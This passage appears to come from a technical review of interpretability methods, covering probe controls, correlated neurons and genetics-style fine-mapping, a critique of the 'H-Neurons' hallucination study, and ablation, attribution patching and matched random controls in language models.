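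*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn random labels. It trained a short prompt that made the language model itself produce the labels. This method reached 74.5% on the control task, 19.8 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same study indicated the opposite. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the network makes word identity easy to read, rather than that the probe learned the labels on its own.

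Researchers can also make the random labels follow a suspected confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning leads to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, as the two-topic example did within each topic. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on these shuffled ones, with an average gain in AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't account for all of their accuracy, though other differences between the states still might.

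## Correlated components and the search for the responsible one

A component that plays no part in a behaviour can still pass every test described so far if it is strongly correlated with one that does. Geneticists meet this problem in almost every study because neighbouring variants tend to be correlated, which is called linkage disequilibrium.

### Why a hit marks a region

Association studies depend on linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between nearby genetic variants. A chip reads a few hundred thousand "tagging" variants, each of which stands in for unread variants around it. But *Strategies for fine-mapping complex traits* explains that the most strongly associated variants are probably only correlated with the one that affects the trait.

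A simple rule gives the size of the false signal. In the model that Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the "Sum of Single Effects" model*, the expected z of variant *j* is

rⱼ₁z₁ + rⱼ₂z₂ + … + rⱼₘzₘ

Here zₖ is the strength of variant *k*'s own effect, which is zero for a bystander, and rⱼₖ is the correlation between variants *j* and *k*. If only one variant has an effect, a bystander's expected z is that variant's z multiplied by the correlation between the two. With r = 0.9 and z = 8, the bystander's expected z is 7.2, so both variants pass the genome-wide threshold of about 5.5. Maadooliat, Bansal and colleagues (2016) prove a squared version of the rule in *The Decay of Disease Association with Declining Linkage Disequilibrium* and show that it holds whether the risky version of the variant is dominant or recessive.

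Noise can also make a bystander rank above the responsible variant. Under this model, that happens in about 4% of studies when r = 0.9 and about 29% when r = 0.99. Yang, Tayeb and colleagues (2025) report in *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* that correlations above 0.99 are common in this kind of work.

When two neurons affect a behaviour, a third neuron with no effect can have a higher z than either, even without noise. Suppose the first two are uncorrelated and each has a z of 5, and the third has a correlation of 0.6 with each. Its expected z is 0.6 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 6. With a threshold of 5.4, as in the earlier scan of Gemma-3-4B, the third neuron would typically be the only hit.

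### Where the correlation comes from in a network

Neurons in the same layer read the same residual stream, so neurons that respond to similar words tend to be active on the same texts. Activity is also correlated across layers, because what an early layer writes to the stream usually remains there for later layers to read. Researchers often train a separate SAE on the stream at each layer, and several of these SAEs can find the same feature.

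In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through the small GPT-2 and correlated the activations of every pair of latents in adjacent layers. One latent for panic and anxiety had a close match in each successive layer through the first six, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. If panic were linked to a behaviour, a scan of all layers could report every one of these latents as a separate hit. Such matches are common, but with a cut-off of 0.95, more than half of the latents had none in the neighbouring layer, and in later layers the share without a match rose to about 80%.

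An early latent may well cause its later copy to activate, whereas a genetic variant doesn't produce the variant next to it, so both latents can be responsible for a behaviour. Correlation is a poor guide to whether this happens. When Balcells and colleagues ablated latents and measured the change in the next layer, the size of the effect was only weakly related to the correlation.

### Why L1 regression picks one of a group

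A joint regression with an L1 penalty often keeps only one of two similar neurons. The choice is close to arbitrary because the penalty barely distinguishes between them. Suppose two neurons have identical scores and the best prediction needs a total weight of 1. The penalty, λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂|), equals λ whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half. If the scores differ slightly, the neuron that happens to fit the sample better tends to get all the weight.

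An L2 penalty, λ(θ₁² + θ₂²), spreads weight across correlated neurons. If two neurons have a total weight of 1, the penalty is λ when one neuron gets all of it but only λ/2 when they share it equally. Almost every neuron keeps some weight, so the regression doesn't select a subset. The elastic net adds the L1 and L2 penalties and tends to keep or drop correlated neurons as a group.

Vaddi and Vaddi measured how much the choice varies. They refitted 60 of their L1 regressions with five random seeds each and compared the resulting lists of neurons by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity averaged 0.467 and ranged from 0.351 to 0.640 between regressions. At the average, two lists of 100 neurons would share about 64, so more than a third of each list would be missing from the other. The overlap is still far above chance,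 and Vaddi and Vaddi take this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a genuine signal.

### Fine-mapping

Geneticists call the search for the responsible variants within a region fine-mapping. The simplest method is a conditional test, which adds the strongest variant to the regression as a covariate and tests the others again. Once the right variant is in the model, its correlated neighbours lose their association, as *Single-cell genomics improves the discovery of risk variants and genes* explains. For weak effects, the z of variant *j* after adjusting for variant *k* is approximately

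(zⱼ − r zₖ) / √(1 − r²)

For the bystander in the first example, this gives (7.2 − 0.9 × 8) / 0.44 = 0. For the responsible variant, after adjusting for the bystander, it gives (8 − 0.9 × 7.2) / 0.44, or about 3.5, so a researcher can tell the two apart. With r = 0.99, the responsible variant's adjusted z would be only 1.1, and raising it to 3.5 would take almost ten times as much data.

Conditional tests can also uncover variants that the first scan missed. Suppose two variants have a correlation of 0.8 and equally strong effects in opposite directions, which would give expected z-scores of 8 and −8 if the variants were uncorrelated. In an ordinary scan the effects largely cancel out, and the expected scores are only 1.6 and −1.6. Adjusting each variant for the other raises them to 4.8 and −4.8. A region can also contain several signals. In an analysis of asthma, Yang and colleagues found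 evidence of four distinct risk variants at one place on chromosome 10.

When the data can't identify a single variant, reporting a set is more honest. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) introduced a widely used method for this, SuSiE, in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*. The name stands for "sum of single effects", because the model writes the list of all the variants' effects as a sum of several lists, each with exactly one nonzero entry. For each single effect, the method calculates the probability that each variant is the one responsible. It then adds variants to a credible set, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. *Integration of Expression QTLs with fine mapping via SuSiE* defines a 95% credible set as one with at least a 95% probability of containing a variant with an effect.

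If there is only one effect and every variant is equally plausible beforehand, each variant's probability of being responsible is roughly proportional to exp(z²/2). The table applies this to a responsible variant with z = 8 and to bystanders whose z is exactly its expected value.

| Bystanders | Probability for the responsible variant | Size of the 95% credible set |
|---|---|---|
| One, with r = 0.9 | 99.8% | 1 |
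| One, with r = 0.99 | 65% | 2 |
| Ten, each with r = 0.99 | 16% | 11 |

To estimate several effects, SuSiE updates one at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats the cycle until the estimates converge. The researcher sets the maximum number of effects.

Credible sets can be large. *Psoriasis risk allele function in activated Th1/17 cells* cites a study of psoriasis in which they covered 74,000 letters of DNA on average and contained dozens of highly correlated variants. The stated probability also holds only if the responsible variant is among those tested. Yang and colleagues note that even a variant with a high probability may only be correlated with a responsible variant they could not measure. A scan of SAE latents has the same limitation, because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly and may have no latent for the responsible feature.

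### Testing groups of components

Knockoffs already perform a conditional test, but they have little power to separate strongly correlated variables. Chu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS*, instead test whether a whole group of variables carries information about the trait that the other groups lack. They form the groups by clustering variants with a correlation cut-off of 0.5.

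Testing groups helps because the copies have to satisfy fewer conditions. In ordinary knockoffs, swapping any single variable with its copy must leave the correlations unchanged. If two latents have a correlation of 0.99 and both copies are made equally different from their originals, each copy must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. If the two latents form a group, the correlations only have to stay unchanged when both are swapped together. When the pair is uncorrelated with all other latents, its copies can be uncorrelated with the originals. *Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only?* (2024) reports that group knockoffs retain power where single-variable knockoffs perform poorly. However, a hit identifies a group but not which of its members matter.

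No published study appears to have used SuSiE, credible sets or group knockoffs on neural network components. Enkhbayar, who tested latents one by one, suggests selecting groups first and then narrowing the selection within them, but leaves this to future work.

Transferring this approach from genetics to neural networks would not be simple. Genetic variants correlate mostly with their neighbours on the genome, so Chu and colleagues could divide the genome into 1,703 nearly independent blocks of roughly a hundred to a thousand variants each. The neurons of Gemma-3-4B have no comparable order, and a full table of their correlations would have about 121 billion entries. A researcher could instead start with the hits from a marginal scan and add the components most correlated with them.

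Conditional tests can also reject real causes in a network. If an early latent promotes hallucination only through its copy in a later layer, it adds no information once the later latent is in the regression. A credible set would then tend to include the later latent rather than the early one, even though ablating the early one might have the same effect on the answer.

### The re-examination of the H-Neurons

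Cavus and colleagues proposed five checks for any claim that a few neurons are the location of a behaviour, and applied them to the H-Neurons:

1. Correlation: how strongly is each selected neuron correlated with neurons that were not selected?
2. Stability: does the regression select the same neurons on resampled data?
3. Penalty: are the neurons that an L1 regression selects also at the top of an L2 regression?
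4. Intervention: does changing the selected neurons have more effect than changing random neurons from the same layers?
5. Overlap: do separate scans on other datasets and models select the same neurons?

They used Gemma-3-4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. As in the original study, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. Gao and colleagues had excluded refusals, but they counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of their selected neurons may be linked to refusing. Their regressions on Gemma selected between four and ten neurons, compared with about 35 in the original.

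The selected neurons predicted hallucination on held-out answers. In Gemma, the AUC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say the first two results exceed the original ones, but they compare different quantities. Their figures are AUCs minus 0.5, while the original figures are gains in accuracy over randomly chosen neurons. They don't report how well randomly chosen neurons detect hallucination.

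The next table gives the results of the first three checks on Gemma. The TriviaQA column comes from a repeat run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Check | Level that raises concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one | above 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard similarity between resampled runs | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
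| L1-selected neurons also at the top of the L2 ranking | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

All three datasets fail all three checks, although the BioASQ lists narrowly miss the stability cut-off. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the regression picks representatives from groups of correlated neurons. They describe their cut-offs as rough guidelines.

The result of 19 out of 22 in the first check is weaker evidence than it looks. The check takes the highest of nearly 348,160 correlations for each neuron, which can be large by chance if there are few answers. The paper doesn't give the number of answers left after the filter. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.15 with 1,000 answers, 0.45 with 100 and 0.7 with 35. Chance of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain the result unless the filter removed nearly all the answers.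 But real scores can have extreme values. If one answer in 1,000 is 30 standard deviations above the average for two neurons, that answer alone gives them a correlation of about 0.9.

The check also lacks a control. If 86% of all neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.7, a random selection would be expected to produce about 19 out of 22 as well. Neurons with a correlation of 0.7 are also hardly interchangeable. By the rule for bystanders, if one neuron has a z of 8, its partner has an expected z of 5.6, and fine-mapping could easily separate them. The highest correlations in the study ranged from 0.613 to 0.973, and only those near the top of that range make the choice of neuron close to arbitrary.

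The other two checks are more direct evidence that the lists are unstable, though correlation may not be the only cause. Each resampled dataset leaves out about 37% of the original answers, so a neuron weakly linked to the behaviour may drop off the list even if no other neuron is closely correlated with it.

### Overlap between datasets and models

Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. Three neurons appeared in both Gemma's list for TriviaQA and MedGemma's list for BioASQ. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also in Gemma's list for BioASQ.

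Four shared neurons would be very unlikely (p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷) if each scan drew its neurons at random from all 348,160. But this null hypothesis is too easy to reject, since even scans for unrelated behaviours might share neurons whose scores vary a lot. Unless the researcher first puts all scores on the same scale, an L1 regression tends to select these neurons because they need less weight to have the same effect on the prediction. Running the same regression on an unrelated label, such as whether the question mentions a date, would show how much overlap to expect.

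### Did suppressing the neurons matter?

Cavus and colleagues intervened by setting the activations of the selected neurons to zero or doubling them, using 500 new questions and five random seeds. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
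| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.4 percentage points, while suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as statistically significant beyond the random baseline, but the test they report, McNemar's test for paired answers, compares suppression only with the unchanged model (p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma). They report neither a test of the one-point difference between selected and random neurons nor the spread across random sets, so it is unclear how often a random set would lower accuracy by 2.4 points.

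The p-values may also be too small. In MedGemma, the change of 0.9 points is four or five answers out of 500, which is too few for McNemar's test to give p = 0.026, so the test seems to have pooled the five runs. If those runs used the same questions, the pooled answers were not independent.

Another problem is that suppressing these neurons produced fewer correct answers, when it should have produced more if they promoted hallucination. Doubling their activation also lowered accuracy in both models, as expected if any disturbance of these neurons does some harm. One possible explanation for the drop after suppression is that the study kept neurons with negative weights, which are more active on correct answers, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the intervention damaged the models' general abilities.

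Vaddi and Vaddi found no clear effect in a similar experiment with three models and 200 questions per subject. Setting the selected neurons to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 percentage points. They call the neurons "diagnostic markers" rather than "causal levers", at least when a scan selects so few.

### Detecting a behaviour and locating it

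Cavus and colleagues recommend treating detection and localisation as separate claims, and their own results support this. The lists of neurons for NQ-Open and BioASQ did not overlap, yet the regression trained on NQ-Open reached an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Information about hallucination must therefore be available from more than one set of neurons.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar gap in GPT-2 small. Of 24,576 SAE latents in one layer, 307 were significantly correlated with whether a statement was correct, but the best one explained less than 6% of the variation. Linear probes, which combine many activations, explained more than 35%. Some of the difference may come from the layers used, because the SAE was for layer 6 and probes worked best at layer 11.

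An arbitrary choice within a correlated group does little harm when building a detector, which only needs neurons that predict hallucination reliably on new questions. Any member of the group may do that. The choice matters much more for suppressing hallucination, because removing a neuron that doesn't contribute to it will have no effect, and removing one of several neurons with the same effect may leave the others to produce the same answer.

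Showing that hallucination is located in particular neurons requires comparing them with the neurons most strongly correlated with them. Cavus and colleagues propose a control that would intervene on these correlated neurons, but they have not yet run it. They also suggest ablating neuron 4146 in layer 16 by itself. If suppressing the neurons correlated with it changed the answers just as much, the scan would have found a group involved in the behaviour, and would have selected that neuron from the group largely because of chance variation in the sample.

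## From association to the effect of an intervention

A hit can pass every statistical check and still have almost no effect when a researcher changes it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. An association method had selected 39 SAE latents for this kind of question. Removing the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though removing the top-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration.

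An association scan may flag a part that the rest of the network doesn't use, as could be the case with the rare-surname neuron. Geneticists can edit a suspect variant in cells or mice, but they can't change it in a person and see whether the disease still develops. In a network, researchers can run the same prompt with and without a change, and the difference between the outputs is the effect of the change on that prompt.

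### Ways to intervene

Most interventions on an SAE latent add a multiple of its direction **d** to the residual stream. In the table, f is the latent's activation at a token, and the examples assume f = 3.

| Intervention | Addition to the stream | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | −f**d** | −3**d** |
| Mean-ablation, where the latent's average is 0.5 | (0.5 − f)**d** | −2.5**d** |
| Patching from another prompt, where its activation is 1 | (1 − f)**d** | −2**d** |
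| Steering with a chosen strength of 6 | 6**d** | 6**d** |

Latents are often zero, but an attention head may never output exactly zero. Removing the head by setting its output to zero can therefore put the network in a state that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage. Mean-ablation reduces this problem. Patching avoids unnatural values for the component itself, because it copies a value the network produced on another prompt, such as the same question with a famous name in place of an obscure one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) traces patching to work from 2020.

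Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a component. Patching can also test whether a few components are enough to produce it. The researcher runs a prompt on which the behaviour is absent, sets the chosen components to the values they had on a prompt where it is present, and calculates how much of the difference in output this recovers. On the task with John and Mary, Asiaee found that patching three heads of the small GPT-2 recovered 96.4% of the difference.

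A small programming error can make an ablation test the wrong thing. Each layer of GPT-2 puts the outputs of its heads side by side, then mixes them by multiplying by a matrix. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that was meant to remove one head but zeroed part of the result after this mixing, which removed a little of every head's output instead. Across the 144 heads of the small GPT-2, the effects it measured had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones. The correct and incorrect lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

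Huang also recommends measuring the log-probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. The small GPT-2 got 99.5% accuracy on a word-copying task and 0% on simple addition. No ablation can lower an accuracy of 0%, and when accuracy is near 100%, an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing its answers.

### The gradient shortcut

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components together, without a separate run for each one. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when each activation changes slightly. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, produces the gradient for every activation in the network. *AtP* (2024) reports that the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components there are.

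Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution of an edit as

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Here H is the activations, Δ(H) is the edit, and F(H) is the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. ∇F(H) is the gradient, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and E is the average over prompts. Suppose a latent has an activation of 3 at one token, and each unit along its direction there raises the log-probability by 0.02. Zero-ablation removes all 3 units, so its estimated effect is −3 × 0.02 = −0.06.

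Estimating effects from gradients takes little compute, which weakens the main argument for scanning by association first. If the output is the log-probability of a known answer, a researcher can rank every component by its estimated effect using a few times the compute of an association scan. But a grader's verdict that a long answer is false has no gradient, so an association scan is still the easier starting point for behaviours judged that way.

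The estimate is a linear extrapolation from the current activations, so it fails where the output curves. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were too large by a factor of about two. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error is a missing quadratic term, which one further calculation can provide. The error may also be concentrated in a few components. In an experiment on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of it to four components, whose effects a researcher could measure exactly. The estimates are much less accurate for some models. In one that controls robots, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects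 (r = 0.089).

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examines how attention can hide an effect almost completely. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.001, and an edit raises the score behind that weight by 6.9. The weight rises to about 0.5, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a rise to only 0.008.

### Why associations do not determine effects

An association scan uses only the activations and outputs that its prompts produce. Guo and colleagues proved that this information does not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Imagine a network with two activations, a and b. One prompt gives a = 0 and b = 1, with an output of 0. Another gives a = 2 and b = 1, with an output of 1. The formula

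output = a/2 + t(b − 1)

fits both prompts for every value of t, because b is 1 in both. Raising b by 1 changes the output by t, which could be any number, positive or negative. No correlation, probe or significance test on these prompts can reveal it, but the gradient can.

In Guo and colleagues' data, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the activations varied between prompts. This is partly because they compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length. Each prompt has thousands of activations, but no group had more than 11 prompts. With many thousands of varied prompts, the activations would vary in more directions, and if they varied in every direction, the proof would no longer apply.

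Even then, a probe can give the wrong effect. Guo and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the output on a latent's activation and multiplied its slope by the size of the edit. They call the result the probe-implied change, ρ(Δ), and proved that

ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

The three terms are:

- **s, the Stein residual:** the regression measures a slope across prompts, which can differ from the average slope of the network's response at each prompt.
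- **c, the omitted-variable term:** across prompts, other activations rise and fall with the latent, but they stay fixed when the researcher edits it alone.
- **e, the edit-gradient covariance:** an ablation makes a larger edit on some prompts than on others, and the network may be more sensitive on those prompts. Steering adds the same amount every time, so this term is zero.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column of the table is the exact average effect of the edit, calculated from the output formula.

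| Source of the gap | Activations and output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | x is −1 or 1; output x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| c | x₁ and x₂ always equal; output x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e | x is 0 or 2; output x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The example with two equal activations is the simplest case of correlated components. The network uses only x₂, so steering x₁ does not change the output, but a scan would report both because x₁ also predicts the output perfectly. In the ablation example, the probe is exactly right and the attribution is twice the true effect. The attribution is too large because the gradient describes only the start of the edit, and the response flattens as x approaches zero.

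### The test on four models

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, languages and occupations, giving antonyms, adding numbers and completing the sentence about John and Mary. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to test them. They measured the output as the log-probability of the right answer, in standard deviations for that task.

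Their main association method, FDFI, allows for correlations between latents, and they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to its results at the 0.05 level. This selected 799 pairs of a latent and a task, of which 756 had enough test data. The last column of the table compares sets of latents chosen by attribution with sets chosen by FDFI. A positive number means that ablating the attribution sets had the larger effect.

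| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient, median | Correct sign for ablations: gradient / probe | Correlation with actual ablation effects: gradient / probe | Attribution sets minus FDFI sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% / 21% | 0.94 / 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% / 22% | 0.60 / 0.20 | −0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% / 17% | 0.57 / −0.05 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% / 35% | 0.97 / 0.42 | 0.21 |

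Taken at face value, the median figures mean that a probe overstates the effect of steering by a factor of roughly 20 to 35, but much of this could be sampling noise. In simulations where the true coefficient equalled the attribution, noise in the estimated coefficient alone lowered the median share to between 7% and 23%. The observed shares were lower than in any of the 20,000 simulations for each model, so noise alone doesn't explain the gap, but the true factor may be far smaller than 20.

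The probe predicted the sign of ablation effects correctly only 17% to 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, because it read only the last token of the prompt. If a latent was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. They later fitted probes to averages over all the prompt's tokens. These probes almost never predicted no change, but between 16% and 54% of their predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution. The gradient predicted direction better than the probes, though in the two Gemma models it predicted the size of the effects much less well.

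Small steering steps are an easy test for attribution, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step. Attribution passed for all 380 latents that Guo and colleagues tested with small steps. When they steered by as much as a latent's highest activation, the response differed from the attribution by more than half for 4% to 24% of the FDFI latents, depending on the model. At five times that strength, the share rose to 65% to 74%. Researchers often need strong steering to change what a model writes, so they should test attribution at the strength they intend to use.

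Guo and colleagues compared methods of choosing latents. They used part of the data to choose at most ten latents per task with each method, then ablated each set on the rest of the data. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than the sets chosen by FDFI, the association method, in three of the four models, but FDFI did better in Gemma-2-2B. Across all four models, the difference between attribution and FDFI could be due to chance.

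This comparison favours attribution because Guo and colleagues chose the attribution sets to have the largest predicted total effect, so the latents in each set mostly change the answer's probability in the same direction. A ranking by absolute correlation can mix latents that raise this probability with others that lower it, and their effects may cancel when the researcher removes them together. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, a large effect may also not be a useful one. Someone who wants to reduce hallucination needs components whose removal makes false answers less likely without affecting true ones.

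### Latents that respond and latents that act

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer a simpler reason why hits may be poor choices for steering, which is that many latents respond to a word in the text but barely affect what the model writes. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction favours most when applied directly to the model's vocabulary. They also found the tokens that activate the latent most strongly, and its input score is the share of these that are on the list.

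For the output score, they boosted the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where p is the probability of the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions, r is its rank, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The score is P with the boost minus P without it.

One latent in Gemma-2-2B, which responds to the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, which promotes the word "hair", has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Among 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few scored highly on both measures. High input scores were typical of the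 first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical of the last third.

An association scan of activations on the prompt cannot distinguish these two kinds. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, in tests of several steering methods, that selecting the latents with the highest association scores was not the best choice.

When Arad and colleagues dropped latents with an output score below 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a steered text rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Dropping the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether a latent promotes those same tokens. AxBench is a more independent test, in which a language model grades steered texts on whether they express the intended concept, how fluent they are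 and how well they follow instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published AxBench results for SAEs, but their own run without the filter had already beaten those results. Compared with that run, the filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (a factor of 1.2).

The choice of SAE can matter as much as the choice of latent. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated latents that each respond to one word. This significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model and SAE. But with one family of SAEs, the word nearly always returned close to its original rank, a sign that other parts of the network can compensate. So if ablating a latent has no lasting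 effect, the reason may be the SAE rather than the network's use of the concept.

### Matched controls

Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so the effect of ablating the hits needs a comparison. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose the hits on one set of prompts.
2. Ablate them on fresh prompts and record the average change in log-probability.
3. Draw many random sets with the same number of components in the same layers, matched to the hits for activity and for the size of the edit, and ablate each in the same way.
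4. Calculate a p-value as in a permutation test, from the number of random sets with an effect at least as large as that of the hits.
5. Repeat the experiment on a behaviour that the hits should not affect.

Huang did most of this for a task in which GPT-2 small reads four words and must repeat them. Huang used 100 examples to choose the five attention heads whose ablation hurt performance most. On another 100 examples, ablating these heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen heads, so p was about 0.001.

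The fifth step was less successful. Intervening on the five chosen heads hurt copying more than it hurt addition, but random heads showed as large a difference in 7.8% of draws, and in 27.4% when Huang repeated the test with more examples. The five heads clearly matter for copying, but they may also matter for many other things, so Huang doesn't claim that they perform the copying. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the general point that an intervention can establish that a component matters without identifying what it computes. In a scan for hallucination, ablating a hit might only make the model refuse more often, so the obvious comparison is with questions that the model answers correctly.

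Matching for the size of the edit can change the conclusion. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one head of Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much harm as ablating heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with similarly large output weights. For SAE latents, *PhysSAE* (2026) used the ten latents closest to the target in average activation and in the length of their direction as controls. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matched whole sets of latents, adding random latents to the control set until the total vector removed was about as long as the one removed with the hits.

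Comparing an intervention with a few random sets of neurons is not enough. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared the neurons for each of 16 concepts with random sets of the same size. Some random sets did great damage because they included neurons the model depends on heavily. The spread of the random effects kept growing with more draws, so a standard deviation from 20 sets would be unreliable. With 320 random sets per concept, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, just low enough to pass a Holm correction for 16 tests. Eight of the 16 concepts passed at the end of training. The suppression experiment on the H-Neurons reported only an average for its random sets.

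The random sets also show whether the prompts are too sensitive. *Prune to Probe* (2026) rejects any case in which random interventions move the output substantially, even if the chosen neurons move it much more. This strict rule guards against overinterpreting an effect when the model was close to changing its answer anyway. Random controls do not replace the comparison Cavus and colleagues proposed between a hit and its closest correlates.

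### Choosing interventions along the way

Researchers seldom fix all their interventions in advance. If ablating one head has a large effect, they tend to run more tests on that head, and a plain average of the results gives it too much weight. To correct for this, Asiaee requires the researcher to state at the start which prompts and interventions the claim covers. Each result then gets less weight if its intervention came up more often than the claim requires, and more weight if it came up less often.

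Suppose the claim is about the average effect of ablating 100 components one at a time. The researcher picks the component at random in 70% of tests and uses the other 30% on one component that looks important. That component comes up in 30.7% of tests instead of 1%, so each of its results gets a weight of 1/30.7, or about 0.03. Every other component comes up in 0.7% of tests and gets a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the average effect across all 100 components. The researcher can change the favoured component after every test, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the next test's result. Asiaee's anytime-valid intervals also remain valid, because no weight can exceed 1.43.

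The method makes adaptive testing valid but not necessarily faster. Asiaee tried it on simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When earlier failures guided the sampling, it took a median of 3,800 tests to prove that a good version agreed with the original in at least 90% of tests, compared with 1,217 for ordinary sampling. Proving that a bad version agreed in fewer than 70% took 118 tests with guided sampling and 88 with ordinary sampling.

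The conclusion also depends on which intervention the researcher chooses. One simplified network agreed with the original in 98% of tests when each of its units had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 56%. Similarly, a component may matter for hallucination under zero-ablation but hardly at all under patching, so a claim about its effect has to name the intervention.

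## Scans that compare models instead of prompts

The design closest to a genetic study treats each trained model as an individual. Every model answers the same questions, and the trait is a measure of its behaviour, such as the share of its answers that are false. Each column of the table holds a weight, or a component's average activation over the questions, and the scan tests whether models with higher values in that column give more false answers.

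Comparing models on the same questions removes one source of false hits, because the topic of a question can't explain why one model hallucinates more than another. But unlike a scan that compares prompts, this scan detects components that differ between models that hallucinate often and models that rarely do. It would miss a component that causes hallucination to the same extent in every model.

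No published study appears to have run such a scan on language models with anything like the sample sizes of genetics.

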